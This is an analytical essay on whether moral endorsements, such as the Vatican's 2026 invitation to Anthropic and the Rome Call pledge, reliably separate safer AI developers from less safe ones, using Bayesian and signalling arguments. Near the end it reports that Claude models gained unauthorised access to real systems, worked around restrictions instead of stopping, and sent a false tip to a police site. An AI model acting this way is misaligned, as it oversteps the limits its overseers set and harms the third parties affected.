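# Can outside moral endorsements reliably tell safer AI developers from less safe ones?

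## How an endorsement carries information

An endorsement is any public act by an outside body that an audience can read as approval of a company. AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, now receive endorsements from some unexpected sources. Their executives have been asking faith leaders for advice, according to PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). A co-founder of the developer Anthropic spoke at the Vatican's 2026 presentation of a papal encyclical on artificial intelligence, according to Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. Other outside bodies sign pledges with developers, run projects with them, grade them or certify them. A customer or legislator who sees such an endorsement may conclude that the company develops AI more safely than its competitors do. Whether that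 conclusion is justified depends on how the endorser chose the company and which other companies could have received the same endorsement.

Endorsements are useful mainly because outsiders mostly cannot inspect a developer themselves. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) sorts the qualities of AI systems by how hard they are for outsiders to see. "Credence attributes", such as fairness or security against rare threats, can be seen only through many observations or at great expense. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly a system was tested before release, stay hidden from anyone without inside information. Much of what people mean by careful AI development consists of Potemkin attributes, so someone with inside access has to check them, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust the report.

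### Five kinds of endorsement

Endorsements differ in what the endorser checks beforehand and in what it then claims.

| Kind | What the endorser usually checks | What the endorser claims |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Whether the guest suits the occasion | The guest deserves a hearing |
| Pledge | Whether the company signed | The company has promised to follow certain principles |
| Partnership | Whether a joint project serves the partner's own aims | The project is worth doing with this company |
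| Rating | Evidence on a list of criteria, often public evidence | The company scores this well on these criteria |
| Certificate | Whether a company, product or process meets fixed criteria | It met them when the assessor looked |

The table gives typical cases, but the label alone does not show how much checking took place. Cihon and colleagues distinguish the certifier, who issues a certificate, from the assessor, who examines the applicant, and they note that the examination can range from reading the application papers to auditing systems and processes. Sometimes the applicant certifies itself. A rating may rest on a company's website or on months of testing, and a partner with staff inside a company may see more than a certifier does.

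*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An invitation normally involves neither verification nor evaluation of safety. A host who invites a company's co-founder to speak makes no claim about how well the company protects its models from theft, although some of the audience may think the host has vouched for it.

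A rater can grade a company that never asked for a grade. The other endorsements require the company to agree to a certificate, pledge or partnership, or to accept an invitation, so the companies that hold them have partly selected themselves.

### What "safer developer" can mean

People use "safer AI developer" to mean at least three things. The developer may have better practices for preventing serious harm from its models, such as testing, security, safeguards, incident reporting, and limits on release. Its products may refuse dangerous requests more reliably or make fewer damaging errors. Or its work may lead to fewer harmful outcomes.

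A company can offer the public a well-behaved chatbot while running a more capable model internally with poor security. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should therefore examine whole organisations, since a model that no customer ever uses can still cause harm. Good practices do not guarantee good outcomes, though the two can be linked. Cihon and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified firms were more likely to have the relevant practices and that firms with those practices had better environmental performance. Researchers could link practices to performance because pollution is common enough to measure.

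Severe harm from AI is, one hopes, much rarer, and outcomes are a poor measure of safety when harm is rare. For example, in the 2016 RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years. This gets harder as the cars improve, because there are fewer deaths to count.

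Medical researchers use a shortcut for the same problem, the "rule of three". If none of *n* patients suffers a given side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. Suppose that ten AI developers each work for five years without causing a catastrophe. Even if we generously treat these as 50 independent developer-years with a constant risk, the upper limit is 3/50, or 6% a year for each developer. This clean record is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable, and it gives no basis for ranking the ten developers. The risk also changes as developers change their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

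Less severe harms are easier to count. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to establish acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, though not of deaths. AI developers could similarly be compared on frequent, minor incidents if someone looked equally hard for them at each developer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide for medicine, recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a developer with no reported incidents. For severe harms, an endorser can realistically judge a developer's practices and, in part, its products, so the most workable meaning of "safer" is having better safety practices.

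### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how much an endorsement should change an audience's mind. It needs three numbers. The base rate, *b*, is the share of developers that are safer, before anyone considers an endorsement. The other two are the chance *s* that a safer developer gets the endorsement and the chance *u* that a less safe one gets it. The probability that an endorsed developer is safer is then

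*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *u*).

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 30 are safer, and an endorser approves 80% of the safer ones and 40% of the less safe ones. It therefore endorses 24 of the 30 safer developers and 28 of the other 70. Of the 52 endorsed developers, 24 are safer, or about 46%. The endorsement is informative because it raises the probability that a developer is safer from 30% to about 46%, but an endorsed developer is still more likely to be less safe.

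The likelihood ratio, *s*/*u*, governs the size of the change and is 2 here. The table varies the endorser's behaviour and holds the base rate at 30%.

| Safer developers approved | Less safe developers approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an endorsed developer is safer | Chance that an unendorsed developer is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 46% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% | 9% |
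| 80% | 80% | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.7 | 23% | 42% |

If an endorser approves 80% of safer developers and 80% of less safe ones, its endorsement gives the audience no information about which are safer, even if the endorser worked hard and rejected some applicants. If it approves 70% of less safe developers and 50% of safer ones, its endorsement is weak evidence that a developer is less safe, and a sensible audience would think better of the companies without it.

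The last column shows that the lack of an endorsement can also be informative. When the endorser approves 80% of safer and 40% of less safe developers, it leaves out 6 safer and 42 less safe ones, so a company without the endorsement has only a 12.5% chance of being safer. Absence is informative in this case because most safer developers have the endorsement. It is nearly worthless when the endorser picks very few. If a host invites 5% of safer developers and 0.5% of less safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 10, and an invited company has about an 81% chance of being safer. A company that isn't invited has a 29% chance, which is almost the base rate. An audience should therefore hesitate to think worse of companies that a selective host did not invite, even when the invitation is good evidence in favor of the company that received it.

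A second endorsement can also add information. Two endorsements with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a joint ratio of 4 if the endorsers' decisions are independent among developers of the same type. At a base rate of 30%, this raises the probability to about 63%. If the second endorser simply followed the first, the probability stays at 46%, the same as after one endorsement.

In practice the audience doesn't know *s* or *u*. People tend to neglect *u*, because an endorsed company draws attention to itself and nobody has an obvious reason to ask how many careless companies could have obtained the same endorsement. Economics has a theory of what keeps *u* low.

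### Why a signal must cost the less safe more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who cannot tell how productive an applicant is before hiring, but can see how much education the applicant has acquired. In the simplest version of the model, education does not raise productivity, and Spence asked whether it can still inform the employer.

Each applicant is worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y*, counting time and effort as well as money, but costs the more productive only *y*/2 because they find study easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises an applicant's pay by 1. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, that gain exceeds the cost for the more productive applicants but not for the less productive. If *y\** is 1.5, for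 instance, the cost is 0.75 for a more productive applicant and 1.5 for a less productive one. Only the more productive applicants then reach the threshold, so the employers' belief that education indicates productivity proves correct.

Economists call this a separating equilibrium. Autor's lecture notes, *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, contrast it with a pooling equilibrium, in which both groups do the same thing. Spence's model allows pooling too. Suppose half the applicants belong to each group, and employers pay 1.5, the average productivity, to those with an education level of only 0.4 and 1 to those without it. Meeting the requirement raises pay by 0.5 and costs one group 0.4 and the other 0.2, so everybody studies. The requirement is stable, but employers learn nothing from it about which group an applicant belongs to.

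Spence's central condition is that a signal must take less money or effort to acquire as the hidden quality rises. Without that difference, no education requirement could separate the two groups. Even with it, the requirement must be set at a suitable level. Raising it further once it separates the groups only wastes resources.

Applied to AI developers, the condition rules out many endorsements. Signing a list of principles takes a careful developer and a careless one about the same few hours of a lawyer's time, so both will sign if it earns them any goodwill. An endorser that asks for security logs, test records and private interviews with staff, and that may publish what it finds, is much harder for a careless developer to satisfy. A developer that already keeps the logs and runs the tests has little to do except hand over the records, while its careless competitor must either build what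 is missing or risk a damaging report. Making an endorsement burdensome is not enough to separate the two. A certificate that demands a lot of paperwork may mainly sort companies by the size of their compliance departments, and Cihon and colleagues caution that onerous assessments can drive away applicants who would have passed.

A 2023 brief by CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the idea of costly signals to AI and describes four ways a company can send them. It can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example in testing facilities, or accept costs in instalments, such as continuing verification. It can also bear reducible costs, which it pays up front and may recover depending on how it behaves afterwards. A pledge works, if at all, by tying hands. This is more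 plausible for a handful of famous AI companies than for Spence's job applicants, who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation. But breaking a pledge is embarrassing only if someone finds out. A careless company risks little by promising a Potemkin attribute, such as thorough testing before release, if no outsider will ever see the test records.

Some time after hiring, the employers in Spence's model also learn how productive each worker is, and they revise their beliefs about education accordingly. The audience for AI endorsements gets little such feedback where severe harms are rare, so people could trust an uninformative endorsement for many years without seeing evidence against it.

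### How endorsements go wrong

Several familiar failures push the likelihood ratio towards 1 or below it. Capture occurs when money, access or shared projects draw an endorser towards the interests of those it judges. Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental conduct look better than it is, and safety-washing is the same practice applied to AI safety. Adverse selection occurs when the less trustworthy companies are the most eager to obtain an endorsement. Rating divergence occurs when raters disagree about the same companies while judging nominally the same quality.

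Even technical evaluators could be captured by the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and observed that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Most had no more access to the models than an ordinary user, and they paid comparatively little attention to how the companies govern risk.

An endorser can be sincere, wise and independent and still leave the audience no better informed about safety. Suppose a religious body meets the leaders of every developer and, without error, endorses exactly those companies whose leaders are sincerely worried about the harm their technology might do. Suppose also that such leaders run 80% of the safer developers and 80% of the less safe ones, because worry does not by itself produce secure data centres or competent testing. This is the row of the table in which the probability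 stays at 30%, because the endorsements correctly identify worried leaders but such leaders are equally common in both groups. Spence allowed for this when he noted that the cost of a signal can track one kind of ability and be unrelated to another.

Leaders' sincere concern may well make some difference to safety practices. If sincere leaders ran 80% of the safer developers and 60% of the less safe ones, the same endorsement would raise the probability that a developer is one of the safer ones from 30% to about 36%. To do much better, the endorser would have to examine something more closely tied to safety practices than leaders' sincerity, and good judgement cannot replace the access this requires. A moral authority that sees only what a company chooses to show will see much the same thing at a careful company as at a careless one with capable communications staff.

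Even an accurate certificate can fail to distinguish safer developers from less safe ones. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways certification fails. In "symbol-substance decoupling", certified companies do not actually meet the criteria. In "means-ends decoupling", they meet the criteria, but this does not achieve the programme's purpose. For example, an assessor could correctly confirm that every engineer at a company has taken an ethics course, but if less safe developers are just as likely to meet that criterion, the certificate has a likelihood ratio of 1.

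## The Vatican's invitation to Anthropic in 2026

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in the Vatican's Synod Hall. An encyclical is one of the most authoritative kinds of papal document, and this one is largely about artificial intelligence. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sat on the panel with cardinals and theologians. No pope had presented an encyclical in person before, and a senior Vatican source told the National Catholic Reporter (2026) that the organisers had not usually invited "someone from the outside". The Vatican did not grade or certify Anthropic, but many people took Olah's place on the panel as a judgement on the company.

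### How Olah came to speak

The Vatican was talking to technology companies before Anthropic existed. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) dates the first contacts to about 2016, when church officials and Silicon Valley figures began holding conversations in Rome called the Minerva Dialogues. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also had private audiences with Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor.

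Anthropic itself began approaching Catholic thinkers in October 2025, when a colleague introduced Olah by email to Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America. Olah is an atheist who leads Anthropic's research into what happens inside its models, and he was "looking for Catholic voices" on ethical questions. Camosy contacted Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. Green visited Anthropic in December with Brendan McGuire, a local priest who writes about AI. A one-day meeting followed in January, then a series of longer ones with a wider range of religious thinkers.

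Also in January, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude, a document describing the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Anthropic listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe among the document's external commenters. Tighe is secretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education, so a serving Vatican official had advised Anthropic on one of its central documents four months before the launch.

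About 15 Christian leaders then met Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. *Why is AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical?* (Roewe, 2026) dates the meeting to March, while Religion News Service dates it to April. Green recalled long discussions of the "personas" that can appear within Claude, some of which deny their mistakes or blame the user. Some of the guests proposed giving Claude something like the sacrament of confession, since a model trained on internet text may not have learned that forgiveness is possible. At other meetings, participants discussed whether Claude has moral status, how much human labour AI should replace, and the use of AI in war.

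*Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a *New York Times* article in The Salt Lake Tribune, is the most detailed account of these meetings. Elizabeth Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers for it. Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements that barred them from revealing Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company demanded confidentiality for key parts of many conversations. Anthropic wanted advice on how to make its models behave morally, and it wanted to raise the possibility that they are conscious. At an April dinner in an expensive San Francisco restaurant, Rabbi Mois Navon concluded that his hosts were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". Anthropic also gave its guests a mug, a handwritten thank-you note and an orange-bound copy of the constitution, according to Hale's *NYT: Anthropic Nearly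 Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical* (2026), an article in a Catholic newsletter.

During the same months, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government over its refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump responded by cancelling the company's $200 million Pentagon contract and declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred federal agencies from working with it. Anthropic went to court. In March, Camosy organised an amicus brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case, which was signed by 14 Catholic theologians and scholars, including Green. They wrote that the company "was acting as a responsible and moral corporate citizen" and argued that the Church's moral vision supported its position.

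Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's department for human development, first invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei declined, and Olah went in his place. Hale bases this account on Dias's reporting, as well as the explanation that Vatican officials made the invitation because Anthropic appeared to be putting ethics first. The Pentagon dispute was the most public recent evidence for that impression.

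A few days before the launch, Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical, in which Leo writes that "so-called artificial intelligences" have no experiences or body and feel neither joy nor pain. This alarmed Olah so much that he proposed withdrawing Anthropic from the event, according to the *Times* passages that Catholic Culture quotes. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that he decided to go ahead because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. In Rome, he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the prospect of AI consciousness seriously, but Leo kept the passage. The National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) reports that many bishops had received only brief summaries, some cartoon-style infographics and suggested answers for the press.

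Olah told the pope that his researchers find internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this means. Most of his speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), was about other subjects. He said that commercial, geopolitical and personal pressures act on every leading AI company, "including Anthropic", however sincere its people are, and he asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Leo thanked him by name and accepted what he called an invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak".

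### Endorsement or dialogue

The senior Church source who spoke to the National Catholic Reporter called the invitation a sign of the Vatican's desire to take a fuller part in existing dialogues. Another source, quoted in McLellan (2026), *Pope Leo calls to 'disarm' AI in major document*, said the Church was trying to engage "all these companies". Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in meetings between Catholic organisations and AI companies in Rome, cautioned in Roewe's article against seeing Olah's presence as any kind of church blessing. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also grades AI developers on safety, compared the invitation to a papal audience for a head of state. He saw it as recognition of Anthropic's prominence, not an endorsement. He added that the company had shown "genuine goodwill and integrity", according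 to Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'*

Much of the press coverage made the invitation look like more than that. When the Vatican announced the launch on 18 May, the Associated Press story *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encyclical* (2026), published by PBS, called Olah's presence significant because Anthropic has billed itself as the company that puts safety first. The headline of *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented him as the man "the Pope chose to sit beside him". *Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope's AI Encyclical Presentation* described the event as "an unprecedented alliance between the Catholic church and Silicon Valley". A reader who saw only such headlines could easily conclude that the Church had compared the AI companies and picked the best one.

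Some critics spoke of "ethics washing" or "pope washing", meaning that a company associates itself with moral leaders so that customers overlook its other conduct. Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who chairs the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, had "no doubt" that the leading AI companies would love to co-opt religious communities and gain "an ethical imprimatur". The prospect made him nervous, he says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026), although he also thought the encyclical would prove a defining document of the era. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, objected to the combination of nondisclosure agreements and lavish hospitality. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, called the unease about Olah's appearance a "valid concern".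 He feared that people would take the appearance as support for the view that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as its makers can understand what it is thinking.

Defenders replied that the Church cannot influence people it refuses to meet. "So we need to talk to them," said Andrea Ciucci, chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life. McGuire told reporters after the launch that AI leaders were worried by what they were building and had asked for partnership, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to refuse them. Green thought Anthropic's interest in ethics came from "honest people who care about this as a topic". But he also recalled that in 2018, when ethics was widely discussed in Silicon Valley, he and his colleagues developed ethics materials with Google and other companies. He said some of those companies "have had trouble with ethics" since.

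McGuire and Ciucci make a good case for talking to AI companies, but it doesn't depend on Anthropic being safer than its competitors. If partnership is a duty whenever worried developers ask for it, the Church owes the same partnership to a careless developer with worried leaders, and may have more to teach that developer. Green's experience is more relevant to safety, and it is discouraging. He had met companies before that were willing to talk with ethicists, and he couldn't reliably tell from that willingness which of them would behave well.

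### What the Church could see

Anthropic's religious guests did see more than an ordinary customer does. Green called their access to the people who build Claude unusual. Some of their discussions, such as how the model should handle questions about self-harm, bear on the safety of Anthropic's products. AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics, published a participant's account in which Anthropic's team were visibly pained by users' abuse of Claude. One staff member told the group, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." Green likewise says in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the company had realised its power was "outstripping their in-house wisdom".

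These observations are evidence about the staff's sincerity and humility. To assess safety practices, an endorser would want to know, for example, how well Anthropic protects its models from theft, what its tests for dangerous capabilities found and who can stop a release when a test goes badly. None of the published accounts describes the scholars or Vatican officials examining any of this. Leo told the audience in the Synod Hall that the Church does not possess "technical answers". He offered wisdom about human beings and did not claim to judge AI companies' engineering.

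The nondisclosure agreements limited what the public could learn from the meetings. Companies have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished research secret, and participants could still share impressions, such as that the staff seemed thoughtful. Twenty of them talked to Dias. But they could not describe any unpublished results they might have seen, whether those results cast doubt on the company's safeguards or were reassuring, so the public received impressions without the evidence behind them.

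The guests were also a selected group. Luke Burgis, a Catholic writer, said he had declined an invitation "on principle", citing an aversion to "cult-like language", according to Premier Christian News. Green recalls in a Beliefnet report (2026) that some attendees of the Christian meeting at first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended, said that a year earlier she would not have described Anthropic as a company that cares about religious ethics, but "that's changed". Her change of mind is evidence about the company's interest in religious ethics. It would be better evidence about the company as a whole if people like Burgis had also gone, and if the same group had spent as many days at each competitor.

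### Why Anthropic and not a competitor

Nobody has reported that the Vatican considered another AI company for the panel. When Amodei declined, the seat went to his Anthropic colleague. This is a little surprising, because other companies had longer ties to the Church. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed pledge from 2020 that Anthropic has never signed. Anthropic was not the only developer to engage with religious groups in 2026, as OpenAI also took part in the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026).

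What the choice says about safety depends on the reason for it, and several have been proposed:

| Proposed reason | What it would select for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic appeared to be putting ethics first (Vatican officials, as Hale relates from the *Times*) | A public reputation for ethics |
| Anthropic is too prominent to ignore (Boyd) | Size and influence |
| Anthropic had already sought out religious thinkers (Green) | Interest in religion |
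| Olah studies how models reach their outputs (Manalo) | A line of research relevant to safety |
| A leading AI figure would give the encyclical credibility (Camosy) | Fame in the technology industry |

Camosy meant the last of these as a benefit to the Church. He told Religion News Service that Olah is one of the world's leading figures in AI and that his speaking alongside the pope "will give things a kind of credibility". The Church was partly relying on Anthropic's standing in Silicon Valley, while Anthropic benefited from the Church's standing elsewhere. An endorser who needs a guest to add credibility will tend to pick a famous one, whether or not that guest is careful.

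How much the invitation reveals about safety depends on why the Vatican chose the company. Suppose there are ten developers, three of them safer, and the Vatican invites one. If it chooses by fame, and fame is unrelated to safety, the invited company has a 30% chance of being one of the safer three, the same as before the invitation. If it instead chooses by ethical reputation, and this makes each safer developer twice as likely to be invited as each less safe one, that chance rises to 46%. The other nine then have an average chance of about 28%, so the invitation is very weak evidence against them.

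Even the 46% applies only to someone who had not heard of Anthropic's reputation. If the Vatican officials chose the company because it appeared to put ethics first, they relied on evidence that was already in the newspapers. A reader who knew about the Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's image as the cautious company would be counting that evidence twice by treating the invitation as further support. Only something the Vatican had learned privately could justify a further change of mind. Tighe and the other Catholic commenters may have passed on private impressions of the company, but those would mostly have concerned the character of its staff and its model.

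### The Pentagon refusal as evidence

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is a stronger signal than its presence in Rome, because the company lost a $200 million contract and then all its work with federal agencies. Many companies would sign a statement against the misuse of AI, but fewer would give up a customer of that size. The Catholic scholars who backed Anthropic in court could cite a decision that had hurt its business, and Green thought the company deserved praise for standing firm despite those losses.

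By Spence's condition, what the refusal shows depends on which companies would have found it easier to refuse. Companies with good and bad security would have lost the same revenue. Refusing was easier for leaders who would have hated to see their model choose human targets or track their fellow citizens. The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's leaders objected to these two uses, or at least valued a reputation for objecting. It is only indirect evidence about testing, security and incident reporting, which take skill and money as well as conviction.

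A company that gives up revenue to keep one limit may also be more willing to hold back a profitable model when a test goes badly. It has shown that it will keep at least some of its stated limits under pressure from a powerful customer, which makes its other promises a bit more believable. Anthropic had already delayed a new version of Claude in February 2025, after trials indicated that terrorists could use it to develop biological weapons, according to a report in *Time* that Roewe cites. That decision is much closer to the practices at issue than the Pentagon dispute is, since it involved a safety test, a bad result and a later release.

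But the connection is easy to overestimate. The contract was worth about 0.02% of Anthropic's value in May 2026, which some estimates put at $900 billion. The supply-chain designation was potentially far more damaging than losing the contract, though the company could also expect goodwill from customers and staff who admired its stand. Holding back a leading model for six months while competitors release theirs might cost more and earn less goodwill. A company could therefore sincerely refuse to build autonomous weapons and still give in to competitive pressure over testing.

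The refusal was also narrower than some of the praise for it suggested. Green noted that Anthropic has not permanently ruled out autonomous weapons, and says only that today's technology is too unreliable for them. The company had worked with US defence and intelligence agencies before the dispute, and the Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. None of this makes the refusal insincere, but the scholars' brief supports a judgement only about two uses of AI, not about how Anthropic develops its models.

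The signatories' independence also matters. Camosy was the first Catholic thinker Olah approached, and Green had been to several of Anthropic's meetings and commented on its constitution. Both could have reached the same view of autonomous weapons without meeting anyone from the company, since they were applying Catholic teaching to publicly known facts. Their contact with Anthropic would be a bigger problem if they were judging the quality of its safeguards, because they would have to rely on what it had chosen to show them.

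### Whether the Church stayed independent

Leo's refusal to soften the passage on consciousness looks like proof that Anthropic had not captured the Church. He disagreed with his guest on a subject the guest cared about deeply, then let the guest disagree in public. This was unusual, because Vatican events usually have everyone "singing from the same song sheet", as the National Catholic Register puts it.

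The dates weaken this evidence. Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May, ten days before the launch, and Olah's team lobbied the pope's advisers after arriving in Rome. To give way, Leo would have had to reopen a signed text of more than 42,000 words in the last days before publication, on a point of Catholic teaching about the human person. Hardly any pope would do this for a guest, even a friendly one. His firmness shows that Anthropic could not get doctrine changed at the last minute, which few people would have expected.

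Influence is more likely to come earlier and on smaller matters. In the encyclical, Leo says that programmers do not write AI systems directly but create a structure on which the AI "grows". The Philadelphia Inquirer took this as a sign of influence from Anthropic, which describes its technology in the same way, and Olah told the audience in the Synod Hall that AI models "are grown". The shared wording is some evidence of influence, but it is weak, because other AI researchers use the same metaphor and the pope's advisers had been talking to technology companies for ten years. Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the text. Even if the word came from Anthropic, the Church may just have borrowed a useful description from people who know the technology.

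A better test of independence is whether Leo criticised things that Anthropic wanted to protect. His call for strong regulation doesn't meet this test, because Anthropic also favours regulation and had given $20 million to a US political group that backs candidates who support it. But he also attacked the concentration of power and data in a few private companies, including Anthropic, and said that making AI more moral "is not enough" when only a few people decide what counts as moral, a remark quoted by Winfield and colleagues. That remark applies fairly well to Anthropic, which took advice from a bishop on its model's constitution but writes the document itself.

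The Church was probably quite independent of Anthropic on the subjects it knows best, but that independence did not let it see how the company handled security or testing.

### Anthropic's record before and after the launch

Anyone who wanted to judge Anthropic's safety in May 2026 could find better evidence than the invitation. The delayed release of 2025 and the company's support for national standards on transparency and model testing counted in its favour, and *Time* had called it "the frontier AI lab with the greatest emphasis on safety". But a departing employee wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in a letter that Premier Christian News quotes. The company had also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had illegally downloaded nearly half a million copyrighted books to train its models. The settlement is a serious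 mark against its ethics, but is weak evidence of whether the company can prevent a catastrophe.

Less than two weeks after the launch, Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development and warned that humans could "lose control", according to TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026). Calling for everyone to stop requires little sacrifice from a company that continues its own work until the others agree. But the call is consistent with the worries that Olah and his colleagues had expressed to their religious guests, so it adds to the evidence that those worries were sincere.

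On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions Claude had also taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

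These reports are evidence of weaknesses in Anthropic's containment of its models and, in the Philadelphia case, of slowness in noticing a failure. They also show that Anthropic looked for failures and published some embarrassing ones, which is part of good practice. They cannot show whether Anthropic is less safe than a competitor that reported nothing, because the competitor may have had fewer incidents or looked less hard. After the July incidents, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Such a review can examine logs and safeguards that no religious scholar has described seeing, but it would help rank Anthropic against other AI developers only if someone examined them just as closely.

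## The Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge without checks

Six years before Olah spoke at the encyclical launch, another part of the Vatican, the Pontifical Academy for Life, wrote a short pledge called the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The academy advises the pope on medicine and bioethics. Its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed the pledge in Rome on 28 February 2020 together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Any number of companies can sign a pledge, unlike a speaking invitation, which requires the host to choose. What a signature reveals about a company therefore depends on whom the sponsor turns away and what happens to signatories who break their word.

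### The principles and the signatories

The RenAIssance Foundation's *The call* summarises each of the Call's six principles in a sentence. AI systems must be understandable to all (transparency) and must not discriminate against anyone (inclusion). Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does (accountability), and AI systems must not follow or create biases (impartiality). They must be secure and respect users' privacy. The principle of reliability reads, in full, "AI must be reliable". Signatories commit to "follow and comply with" all six.

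It is hard to say what would count as a breach of the Rome Call. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches its outputs, so if the transparency principle is read strictly, every signatory that sells one is breaking its promise. The press release from the launch, reproduced in the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), required only that AI systems be explainable "in principle", which almost any company could claim to meet. The principles also predate today's chatbots and, apart from a general demand for security, barely address the practices that matter most for severe harm, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or holding back a release.

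Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation, a non-profit at the Academy, in April 2021 to spread the Call. The Academy's president also leads the foundation. Five large technology companies have signed the Call so far.

| Company | Signed | Main role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 2020 | Cloud computing, AI products and some models of its own |
| IBM | February 2020 | Business software and some models of its own |
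| Cisco | April 2024 | Networks and security |
| Qualcomm | June 2025 | Chips |
| Salesforce | October 2025 | Business software, including AI agents |

*Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (Holy See Press Office, 2024) gives the date Cisco signed, and *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (De Persis, 2025) gives the date for Qualcomm. Salesforce was the latest to join (Pontifical Academy for Life, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023. Leaders of Buddhism, Hinduism and several other religions signed in July 2024 in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park, where representatives of Microsoft, IBM and Cisco were present, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024). The Call's supporters also include universities, healthcare providers and, since November 2025, a school in Dallas, which the RenAIssance Foundation lists under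 civil society.

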